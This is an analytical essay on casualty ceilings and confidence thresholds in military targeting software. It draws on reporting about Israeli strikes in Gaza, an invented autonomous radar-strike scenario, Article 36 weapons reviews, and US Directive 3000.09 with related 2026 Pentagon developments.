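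In 2014 the Israeli air force bombed the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, after telephoning neighbours and dropping a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 the air force attacked him again, this time without warning, at his siblings' home. His brother said the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

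On the evening of 8 October the high command also limited the number of civilians that strikes could endanger to 500 a day, enough for 25 strikes at the full per-strike ceiling of twenty. Officials described the daily limit as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. The military removed it two days later, and after that no reported limit capped the daily total.

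The harm estimates used to apply these limits were weak. Officers often relied on the sector-by-sector estimate of how many residents had fled, which depended on phones having power and a signal. The model also did not account for people's tendency to crowd together in wartime. American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about it. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes further evidence of such a system. In May 2024 the organisation found data that the Israeli military had apparently posted online by mistake, and the data seemed to include projections of civilian harm by area.

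Even a good estimate could be hours old. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. An expiry time on the estimate would have forced another check.

The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its methods were lawful and the war was hardly comparable to others. A senior officer said the leadership had believed Israel faced an existential threat. In an earlier statement, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the military said its procedures require an assessment of advantage and harm for each strike. The Conversation reported that the military also denied Lavender was an AI system and called it "simply a database".

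The argument resumed in September 2026 with the release of *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. The film draws on testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objected that intelligence and damage estimates were inputs into decisions, not the decisions themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports the military's view that a preset number of acceptable civilian deaths is never meant to make approval automatic.

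That reply is an admission that such numbers exist. There is now little reason to doubt that Israel set casualty ceilings and raised them sharply after 7 October. The Times checked the orders with officers who knew them, and a separate report in the NZ Herald, based on more than a dozen interviews, found that the military had accepted more civilian casualties than in the past. Kingsley's sources said that from November 2023 the military halved the ceiling for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

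How officers used the ceilings is much less certain. Three officers told the Times that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm a man as a militant. Others said they waited until they heard him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The military denies that relying on the list alone was ever its policy. The officers and the military could all be telling the truth, since officers under pressure to produce targets quickly may not follow a policy of individual assessment. The public record does not show how many strikes came close to the ceiling, or what gain officers expected from each.

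Investigations after a strike may not establish who is accountable for the tradeoff behind it. i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026) reports that the military's fact-finding body had reviewed about 150 "exceptional operational incidents". A strike that killed eighteen people when the limit was twenty might not look exceptional. Owen's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended* (2026) counts only two soldiers convicted of harming Palestinians since the war began.

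### An invented strike

Real cases leave too many facts in dispute to show what a ceiling does by itself. An invented one can avoid this.

An army uses a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one attacks radars and needs no human approval once launched. An engineer at the manufacturer has set the confidence score required for an attack at 0.9. The defence ministry has approved the system for use. A theatre headquarters has set a ceiling of five expected civilian deaths, and a battalion commander launches the munition over an area where he expects to find enemy air defences.

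The munition finds a radar and identifies it correctly, with a score above the threshold. Its software predicts four civilian deaths, which is below the limit of five, so the munition attacks. The attack destroys the radar and kills four civilians.

The radar had guided a missile launcher that another unit of the same army had destroyed an hour earlier. Without the launcher, the radar was almost useless to the enemy, so destroying it gained almost nothing.

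The software recognised the radar and predicted the deaths exactly, and everyone followed the rules they had been given. A higher confidence threshold would not have helped, because the object really was a radar. The fault was that the ceiling ignored military advantage. The law limits expected harm in proportion to that advantage ($H \le kA$), but the munition checked only whether $H \le 5$. The two tests agree when the target is valuable enough to justify exactly five deaths. For a less valuable target the ceiling is too permissive, and here $A$ had fallen almost to zero.

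The strike may still have been lawful. Proportionality depends on the advantage the attacker anticipated, and the commander may reasonably have believed that the launcher still worked. Someone in his army knew that it did not, but the facts do not establish whether the commander had been told or could have recalled the munition. The software had no field for the target's military value, so nobody had to assess it.

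### Whether to fix the limits in advance

The strongest argument for encoding limits is that officers make some of their worst decisions when they are frightened or angry. After 7 October, five senior Israeli officers used the same phrase for the mood in the military, *harbu darbu*, meaning to attack an enemy without restraint. A limit of zero or five, set in peacetime and enforced by software, would still apply in that mood. It can also be stricter than the law requires. The American method expressly allowed for this, and a government may want stricter limits to keep an ally's support or to kill fewer people.

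Consistency matters too, because experts differ widely on identical facts. Records also matter. Because commanders had issued written orders, The Times could report that Israel raised its ceiling at 1 p.m. one day and set a daily limit at 10:50 p.m. the next. Outsiders would have found the change much harder to trace if hundreds of officers had each privately become more tolerant of civilian deaths. Software can keep an even better record by logging who changed a setting and its previous value.

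But the Israeli orders are also the best evidence against relying on ceilings for restraint. The leadership raised the limit within hours of the attack, so every officer who used it was applying a decision shaped by the mood of that day. A ceiling does much more to protect civilians from a reckless subordinate than from a reckless headquarters, which can raise it. To protect them from both, the government would have to make the limit hard to raise, for example by requiring a minister's signature and a waiting period. Commanders would object that a war can change faster than this process allows.

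A strict limit also has military drawbacks. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued in Defense Daily that the limit of zero used against Islamic State went far beyond what the law requires and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. A limit of zero can also block a strike that would save many lives.

Another objection concerns scale. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. By early 2026 Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a death toll of around 70,000. Ben Daniel also argues that the killing was intentional and amounted to genocide, which the ceilings alone cannot prove. His narrower point,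 which does not depend on that claim, is that if officers examine only one strike at a time, nobody may be responsible for examining the total.

Feedback could correct some of these errors, but neither army appears to have collected enough of it. Eleven Israeli officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its reviews after strikes. Garlasco made the same complaint about American forces. Without those counts, a headquarters cannot tell whether strikes predicted to kill four civilians usually kill four or fourteen, so it cannot know how many deaths a ceiling of five allows in practice.

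An army that wants to keep numerical limits could also require the commander to enter into the software, before launch, the other half of the comparison, which is what he expects to gain from the target. He would also enter how long that assessment would remain valid. Once that time ran out, the munition would have to receive new confirmation or abandon the attack. Enemy jamming might then block the confirmation and save some radars that were worth destroying. In the hypothetical strike, the commander might still have made the wrong assessment, but there would be a record of what he thought the radar was worth.

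## The duty to review new weapons

In the invented strike, the defence ministry approved the munition before any commander launched it. At that stage, most states have a duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. Lawyers call this a weapons review. It may take place years before the first attack, when engineers can still change an embedded tradeoff.

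### What Article 36 requires

The duty applies whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". It starts when a state pays a company or university to research a design, and continues while the state tests prototypes, signs a contract and brings the weapon into service. A state that buys a weapon must review it even if the manufacturer or another government has already found it lawful.

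The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". It may not use a weapon that is prohibited in all circumstances, such as poison. If only some uses are prohibited, the reviewer can approve the weapon with conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon that a reviewer would allow only against structures and vehicles with no people present.

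The most detailed guidance is *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the ICRC. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* reported in 2019 that an update was coming, but the ICRC does not appear to have published one, and Buchan still relies on the 2006 text.

Lawand and colleagues read the duty broadly, as covering weapons of every type and the ways forces will use them under doctrine, rules of engagement and operating procedures. Such rules often include a casualty ceiling, so on this reading a state might have to review the ceiling as a method of warfare. Buchan reads "method" more narrowly, as a general way of using a weapon, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by drone swarms, and excludes the specific procedures that troops follow. It is hard to say whether a ceiling for a whole theatre of war is a method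 in this narrower sense, because it shapes every strike but is set by an order that a headquarters can change overnight.

### Whom it binds

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol, but not companies. An engineer who sets a confidence threshold therefore has no duty under it to seek a review, although a member government that buys the product does.

The United States and Israel have such a duty only if it is also customary law, and the evidence for that is mixed. Lawand and colleagues say the duty arguably applies to every state, because no state may use unlawful weapons and a state that takes this seriously has to check its weapons. They note that Sweden and the United States set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol. But Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews, which suggests that most parties to the Protocol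 ignore the duty.

Because so many states have joined the Protocol, the practice and views of the few outside it are important evidence of what states accept as custom. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, but has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel has praised reviews as the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, without calling them a customary duty. Sources disagree about whether Israel conducts reviews itself. Buchan counts it among the states that do, while an article in the legal magazine JUSTICE says that the United States, "unlike Israel", has resorted to review procedures.

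The ICRC also derives a duty to review from the Geneva Conventions, which require states to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan accepts this argument but thinks it supports a narrower duty to check a weapon against IHL before forces use it. Probably no one can establish a broader duty for a state outside the Protocol. The narrower duty would let such a state wait until the design was finished, when replacing a poor harm model would be slow and expensive.

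### Why reviewers leave proportionality to commanders

A reviewer examines a weapon in its normal or expected use. The state does not have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

Damian Copeland, a colonel and lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, describes the traditional method of weapons review in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). The reviewer decides whether the item needs a review, then looks for a treaty or customary rule that specifically bans or restricts it. If there is none, the reviewer checks the item against the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The state may then add its own policy limits. The review does not normally cover distinction, proportionality or precautions in particular attacks, because commanders and users are responsible for those.

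This division makes sense for an artillery shell. Whether the shell will cause excessive harm depends on where the gunners fire it, who is nearby and what the commander hopes to gain, and a lawyer who reviews the shell years earlier doesn't know any of these things.

However, the traditional view does not exclude proportionality entirely. Lawand and colleagues call such rules "context-dependent" but still want the reviewer to consider them when a weapon's characteristics make the result foreseeable. If a bomb has a very wide destructive radius, for example, an army may struggle to use it lawfully against a target in a town. The reviewer should attach conditions to the approval, and the armed forces should write them into their rules of engagement.

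### Reviewing the software's share of the judgment

The argument for going further starts from the same idea, that a blast radius belongs in the review because it is a fixed property of the weapon that limits what any commander can lawfully do with it. In the invented munition, the comparison between expected deaths and the ceiling is also a fixed property. The software makes the comparison the same way for every commander, after launch, and no person repeats it. The commander decides when and where to launch, but he cannot change the comparison and may not know that it leaves out military advantage. If the reviewer leaves proportionality to the commander and the commander relies on the munition, no lawyer examines how the munition deals with it.

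The review is the last realistic chance for a lawyer to have the software tested and changed. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and an adviser can still object to the software's part of the weighing on the morning of the launch. But an adviser in the field has little time and no test range. Buchan also doubts that commanders and their advisers will always have the technical knowledge to review AI systems, or access to people who do.

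Copeland proposes adding a "functional review" to the traditional steps. Reviewers would identify each function that the targeting rules govern, such as recognising a target or estimating harm, and decide what standard of compliance it must meet. They would collect performance data and test the function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. The results might show that the weapon can perform a function lawfully in one setting but not in another. Reviewers would also determine how much human control the weapon needs and confirm who is responsible for what. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Rossi likewise conclude that reviews of AI used in targeting must cover targeting law.

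Buchan agrees that reviewers should ask whether a weapon makes proportionality harder to respect, but he leaves the proportionality judgment to commanders, guided by the reviewer's conditions. He imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather and much less well at high speed on rough ground. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist for deciding when to use it. A checklist works for conditions that a commander can check before launch, but less well for one such as "consider the value of the target", because the commander of a loitering munition may not know which target it will find.

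The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) raises a more basic objection that people must make these legal judgments and cannot delegate them to a machine. If that is right, a reviewer who certified software as competent to judge proportionality would be approving something the law forbids. The ICRC instead expects commanders to ensure in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, wherever it operates and for as long as it is active. Commanders cannot do that without knowing how the software behaves. Copeland's tests would therefore be useful even to people who reject the idea of a machine weighing lives, as long as reviewers use them to restrict the weapon and not to certify its judgment.

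### Decision-support software

Lavender, the Israeli program that marked people as suspected militants, does not fire weapons. Whether Article 36 covers such software depends on the phrase "means or method of warfare", which the Protocol does not define. Klaudia Klonowska argued on the ICRC's blog in 2022 that an army's choice of non-weaponized technology may affect its capabilities as much as its choice of weapons, and she called for a review of "technologies of warfare".

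Buchan reaches much the same result without replacing the treaty's terms. He adopts a definition of "means" as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. This would cover Lavender and two other Israeli systems: Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks targets to their homes. It would not cover software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. Buchan considers the three Israeli systems covered even though officers make the final decision.

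The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Under that approach, a program is subject to review if it is an integral part of the weapon, as a targeting sensor installed in a missile is. A program that ranks targets at headquarters probably is not. The ICRC's position paper also leaves decision-support systems outside its scope.

Buchan's reading fits the purpose of the duty better, since a state could otherwise avoid a review by moving the same software from the missile to an office. But it is hard to say how far the duty should extend. Some commentators would review any surveillance system that collects and processes information used in targeting, which could include Israel's phone-based model of Gaza's remaining population. That model probably should be reviewed, because its output determined whether a strike fell under the ceiling, but an archive of satellite photographs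 seems too remote. A reasonable limit would be to review software whose output changes which targets officers consider or what approval a strike needs.

A review can also address a tradeoff that officers may overlook when they approve strikes one at a time. The Where's Daddy? software finds people at home, often with their families. Buchan argues that this purpose alone creates a clear risk of excessive harm, especially when the target is a low-ranking fighter. He would have the reviewer warn commanders of the risk and require a careful damage estimate before each attack. Commanders would also have to consider using a smaller munition or waiting until fewer civilians were present. Israel is not a party to the Protocol, so these are steps that a party with the same software would have to take.

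### Updates, retraining and changed settings

A new version of a weapon may need a new review. Lawand and colleagues require one when a modification alters the weapon's function or when new evidence emerges about its performance or effects. Buchan requires one after a "material change". A lighter drone that burns less fuel doesn't need another review, but software built to defend a state's own networks does if engineers modify it to attack an enemy's networks. The ICRC requires a new review whenever a change to an autonomous weapon, through machine learning or otherwise, affects how it selects or engages targets.

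Copeland and the Australian government favour reviewing an autonomous weapon throughout its life, including in service. Buchan does not think Article 36 requires this. His reading is closer to the text, which applies to "new" weapons, but it depends on somebody noticing that a change to the weapon is material. With a neural network, the engineers may not know whether a change is material until they test the system again.

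The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the attacker's sensors stop recognising the tanks. The attacker may need to update the software within hours. Retraining could fix that problem and create another, for example by making the software more likely to mistake a truck loaded with tyres for a tank. A full review would take too long, but skipping review would leave civilians exposed to the new error.

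Changed settings are an even harder case because nobody has to alter the code. Suppose an officer lowers the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. This more than halves the weight given to a mistaken strike and directly affects which targets the munition selects, so the ICRC's test seems to require a new review. The same reasoning should apply to raising the casualty ceiling from five to twenty, because that changes which strikes go ahead.

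No army will send a munition back to the ministry for review each time someone changes a setting. The reviewer could instead approve a range, such as thresholds from 0.9 to 0.99 and ceilings from zero to two, and require a new review for any value outside it. Engineers could build the range into the software. A headquarters that wanted a ceiling of twenty would then have to ask a lawyer first, which would leave a record of the request.

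### What a test could show

Testers can measure how well software recognises radars because they know which objects in the test are radars. Even this takes a great deal of testing. If the true error rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A system with a 1 percent error rate has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. A developer therefore needs roughly 300 flawless trials to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials, so a desert and a city need separate tests. Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, cites the cost of such assessments as a reason for states to cooperate.

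Buchan adds several reasons to distrust good test results. Developers may not be able to explain why a neural network succeeds, in which case its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may be narrow or biased, and a system that keeps learning may behave differently after the test. An enemy can also exploit the system's weaknesses, for instance by altering the appearance of a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport.

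Testers also have no list of correct answers for proportionality, because experts disagree even on identical facts. A developer could train software to give the average of the experts' answers, but matching that average would not show that the software complies with the law.

Tests can still reveal some failures. Testers can compare the software's forecasts of civilian deaths with what happened in past strikes, if the army counted the dead. They can also use scenarios so extreme that almost everyone agrees on the answer. And they can check whether the software responds to the relevant facts by holding the expected harm $H$ constant in the inequality $H \le kA$ and reducing the military advantage $A$. If the software still attacks when $A$ is close to zero, it is defective whatever the right value of $k$ is. Software that passes could still have a badly wrong $k$, so a pass would not justify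 letting it decide alone.

### What the reviewer answers for

Article 36 does not specify who should carry out the review. The reviewer may be a committee, a single official or, according to Buchan, even a commander with a legal adviser. The duty belongs to the state, so if the reviewer approves a munition after reading the test results carelessly, the state may have breached Article 36, but the reviewer has usually only given the state, as employer, bad advice.

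The Protocol also does not specify what effect the reviewer's opinion has. Lawand and colleagues think it is hard to justify buying a weapon without a favourable finding, and argue that a finding of illegality should stop the purchase. Whether such a finding does stop it depends on each state's procedures.

Outsiders, such as foreign governments and bereaved families, usually cannot tell whether a state reviewed a weapon rigorously, poorly or not at all. A party to the Protocol must tell other parties about its review procedures if they ask, but it has no duty to publish or share its findings. Many reviews are secret for national security reasons. During the drafting of the Protocol, some states proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. The proposal did not win widespread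 support, and states agreed to review their own weapons instead.

The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, argued that national reviews were not enough to deal with autonomous weapons. In work with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, the group pointed to the benefits of publishing some results, involving independent bodies and making clear who is politically accountable for the outcome.

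Reviews may do more to protect officials from liability than to expose them to it. Buchan describes a good review as a risk management tool that helps members of the armed forces avoid individual responsibility for crimes. A commander who follows the review's conditions deserves some of that protection. But if the conditions are vague, both commander and reviewer can try to deflect blame, the commander by citing the approval and the reviewer by citing the conditions. A signed record of the software version, the settings tested and the reasons for approval would make it much easier to establish who was at fault, even if the record remained classified.

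### The radar strike under review

A traditional review of the invented munition would probably not have included the casualty ceiling, which the theatre headquarters sets for its own operations. The reviewer would have examined the warhead, the sensor and perhaps the 0.9 threshold. The munition would very likely have passed, because it attacks radars, which are military objectives by nature, and recognises them accurately.

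Testers in a functional review would not have found the number five either, but they could have found the fault in how the munition used any such number. They could have run the same scenario twice, with the same radar and four civilians nearby, once with the missile launcher working and once with it destroyed. The munition would have attacked both times. The reviewer could then have required a ceiling of zero unless the commander had recently confirmed the radar's value. The ICRC would go further and allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present.

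The army's one reasonable reply would be that the commander could have valued the radars as a group before launch. The ICRC accepts that if loitering munitions attack radars as part of a larger operation against an air-defence system, the commander may assess each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack. But his valuation would have depended on the launchers working, and the munition could not take account of the loss of one.

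The legal adviser at the theatre headquarters would have seen the ceiling of five. The adviser might well have approved it, assuming that someone or something would still weigh the value of each target. The reviewer could have corrected that assumption, but only by testing it and making sure the written conditions reached the headquarters.

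## How states carry out weapons reviews

Article 36 leaves the review procedure to each state, so whether anyone would run those two tests on the radar munition depends on the government that buys it. Buchan's count of fewer than 20 states known to hold reviews would miss any state that reviews its weapons in secret.

### Five procedures

Sweden's review rules are in a 2007 government ordinance, and a 1978 ministerial order set up the Dutch review committee. The British defence ministry described its process in a 2016 booklet, and Australia described its own in a 2018 working paper for the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The United States has published its directive on autonomy.

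| State | Legal basis | Who reviews | When | Effect of the result | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Department policy; not a party to Additional Protocol I | Defence department lawyers; senior officials also decide on some autonomous weapons | Before purchase; the senior officials decide before development and again before fielding | Without senior approval, no development or fielding, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver | The rules |
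| United Kingdom | The Protocol | Military lawyers | At set points in the purchase | Legal advice to the ministry | A description of the process |
| Australia | The Protocol and a defence instruction | Defence department lawyers | Before the weapon enters service | Legal advice to the department | Working papers on the process |
| Netherlands | The Protocol and a ministerial order | An advisory committee | Before purchase | Advice, which the minister can reject | The committee's task |
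| Sweden | The Protocol and a government ordinance | A delegation that the government appoints | From early in the project | The delegation calls for a new design, another weapon or limits on use | The ordinance |

None of the five routinely publishes its findings on particular weapons.

Reviewers differ most in how close they are to the agency buying the weapon. British and Australian reviewers are lawyers advising their own department. Sweden's delegation also includes medical and technical experts, and the agencies that develop or buy weapons must report projects to it early. A doctor can help judge a new bullet, but to judge a targeting system's confidence threshold, the panel would need someone who can tell whether the test data support it.

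A committee whose advice a minister can reject protects civilians less than one with a veto, but it may make accountability clearer. A Dutch minister who buys a munition against the committee's advice is plainly responsible for the decision, while a minister who buys one the committee approved can cite that approval as a defense.

Australia and the United Kingdom have each added measures to address autonomy. In a 2019 working paper, Australia described a "system of control" in which the legal review is one of several layers, from design and testing through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after use. This system covers a casualty ceiling, which a review of the hardware would miss. But people working on one layer can assume that another will catch a fault, as the legal adviser in the invented strike might have done.

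The British rules on military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), issued in November 2024. It requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, so outsiders know which post to ask about. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the standard in JSP 936 is "appropriate human oversight", while the wider British policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgment and care. None of these standards is specific enough to tell an engineer whether to set a threshold at 0.8 or 0.95.

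### Russia, China and Israel

Russia and China are parties to the Protocol, so Article 36 binds them. Russia has supported national reviews in the CCW talks. China wrote in a 2018 position paper that such reviews have positive significance "to a certain extent". Neither has published a procedure detailed enough to show who reviews a weapon, at what stage, or whether a negative finding would stop it.

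Weapons are easier to find out about than the decisions to approve them. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. According to Just Security, it can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainians can examine the wreckage for its sensors and software, but they can't learn from it which Russian official accepted the risk to civilians, if any official considered it.

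Israel may not hold weapons reviews at all. More is publicly known about the casualty ceilings it used in Gaza than about any legal review of the software used in the strikes.

### The American directive

The United States has published much more. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012. The Department of Defense rewrote that policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2023. The new version grew from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the directive showed the department was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the legal and accountability problems.

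Under the directive, the military department or agency responsible for an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must arrange a legal review before buying or modifying it. The review must address the law of war in particular.

Many autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval from senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon reaches the troops, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the other two must approve again. Formal development usually starts after engineers have a preliminary design, so the software may already contain some tradeoffs when officials receive the first request for approval.

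At the first approval, the officials must verify several points about the design:

- Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The weapon keeps to the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it cannot, it breaks off or asks the operator for more input.
- The way it selects and engages targets "accounts for risks to non-targets", consistent with the commander's intent.
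- The design minimises failures, and there are plans for realistic testing, including against an enemy who tries to fool the weapon.
- Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

At the second approval, the officials check how the weapon performed in tests, whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and whether someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. They also need a completed legal review.

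The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how forces use the weapon. This is reasonable for a rule that covers both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a city. It also leaves the three officials to decide how much judgment is enough for a particular weapon.

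The directive's glossary contains a second tradeoff. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Unintended engagements include excessive collateral damage as well as attacks on the wrong target. A rule allowing none would be unworkable, because any weapon that fires might hit the wrong target. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and does not expressly require the officials to record one. It comes closest to assigning the choice of a figure to a named office where it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities, which include establishing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

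Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. That goes further than the text, which requires officials to get approval for such weapons but does not ban them.

### The radar munition in Washington

The hypothetical munition would need both approvals if the Pentagon bought it, because it attacks radars that no operator has selected and is not used to defend a base or a ship.

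The munition could well pass these checks. Its software predicts civilian deaths and compares them with a ceiling, so its developers could argue that it accounts for risks to non-targets. None of the listed checks covers the target's military value, which the munition did not factor in. The legal reviewers might raise this, but only if they hold a functional review instead of a traditional one. The check on time limits might help more. If the commander had limited the search to thirty minutes after his last intelligence report, the munition might have turned back before reaching a radar that no longer mattered.

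Changing a weapon's settings after approval may trigger another review. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 might count as a change to the algorithm, but raising the casualty ceiling from five to twenty does not fit any of these categories well. However, regional commanders must use each weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and approval. A commander who raises the ceiling to twenty is arguably breaking that rule if the approval papers record a ceiling of five, but probably not if they contain no ceiling.

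### Exemptions and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval. Nor do certain weapons that defend bases, ships or uncrewed vehicles under an operator's supervision, as long as they attack objects and not people. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects are also exempt. The defensive exemptions make sense for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because the crew may have only seconds to react and the target is unlikely to contain civilians. Many counter-drone weapons probably qualify too. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has separately tried to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding those weapons.

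The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters more for civilians because it depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on what the weapon can do. The directive addresses this partly by mandating Department guidance that requires officials to document their finding that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. An investigator could use those records to find out who classified the weapon and why.

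The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate duty to arrange a legal review, so that duty appears to remain. A waiver removes a safeguard, but it also concentrates responsibility in the deputy secretary, when it would otherwise be shared among several officials who each approved part of the case.

The directive does not appear to cover target-ranking software used at headquarters, so that software needs no exemption. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The department would then have many more systems to review, and it is already short of staff for responsible AI.

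### Who does the checking

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's AI safeguards on 14 October 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) gives the report's figures. In February, only three of the ten authorised posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI division were filled. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished. The department also counted completed tasks without measuring whether they made its systems more trustworthy.

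Officials must confirm that an AI weapon is consistent with that plan before they approve it for use, and they can hardly do so with confidence when almost half the plan is incomplete. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that, according to officials in the GAO report, the department's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its guidelines.

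### The overdue revision

The memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. By early December no revision was public, so the 2023 version is the latest available to outsiders. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it.

In the memorandum, the White House calls on agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and keep them controllable. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The stated purpose is to stop a supplier from disabling a system in wartime, but this requirement could also help to establish who chose a setting. If the contracts work as intended,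 a manufacturer's engineer could not lower a confidence threshold on a fielded weapon unless an official had agreed to it.

The Pentagon is reorganising the people who would apply the rules. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to link troops with engineers and move decisions and money closer to frontline units (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo dated 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The officials in charge are due to discuss the command's acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation.

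Faster updates could protect civilians by letting engineers fix a weapon that mistakes water tanks for radars within days of its first error. They could also move decisions about thresholds from three senior officials to a unit in the field. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command, and defence agencies and field activities to arrange legal reviews. The duties of regional and other combatant commanders mainly concern how weapons are used. If the new command buys weapons as a military service does, a revised directive will need to make its commander responsible for reviews as well.

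### Gallego's letter and the Pentagon's answer

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) objected that the 90-day deadline and the push for rapid deployment left doubt about whether anyone had analysed the risks. He was especially worried about friendly fire. He also feared that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing local civilians, and that the host country would then restrict American bases or flights.

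Two of his six questions directly concern civilians. He asked what safeguards protect them in host nations, and which staff deal with civilian harm from autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. He did not ask who sets the thresholds or ceilings. He requested answers by 26 June. When he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter, he had not received a reply from Hegseth's office.

The Pentagon told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use, but its own directive also makes military departments responsible for design and testing, lawyers for the legal review, and senior officials for approval. An operator who launches the radar munition can answer for where and when he launched it, but not for why its software does not account for the value of a target, because the people who could have changed that were in Washington or at the manufacturer.

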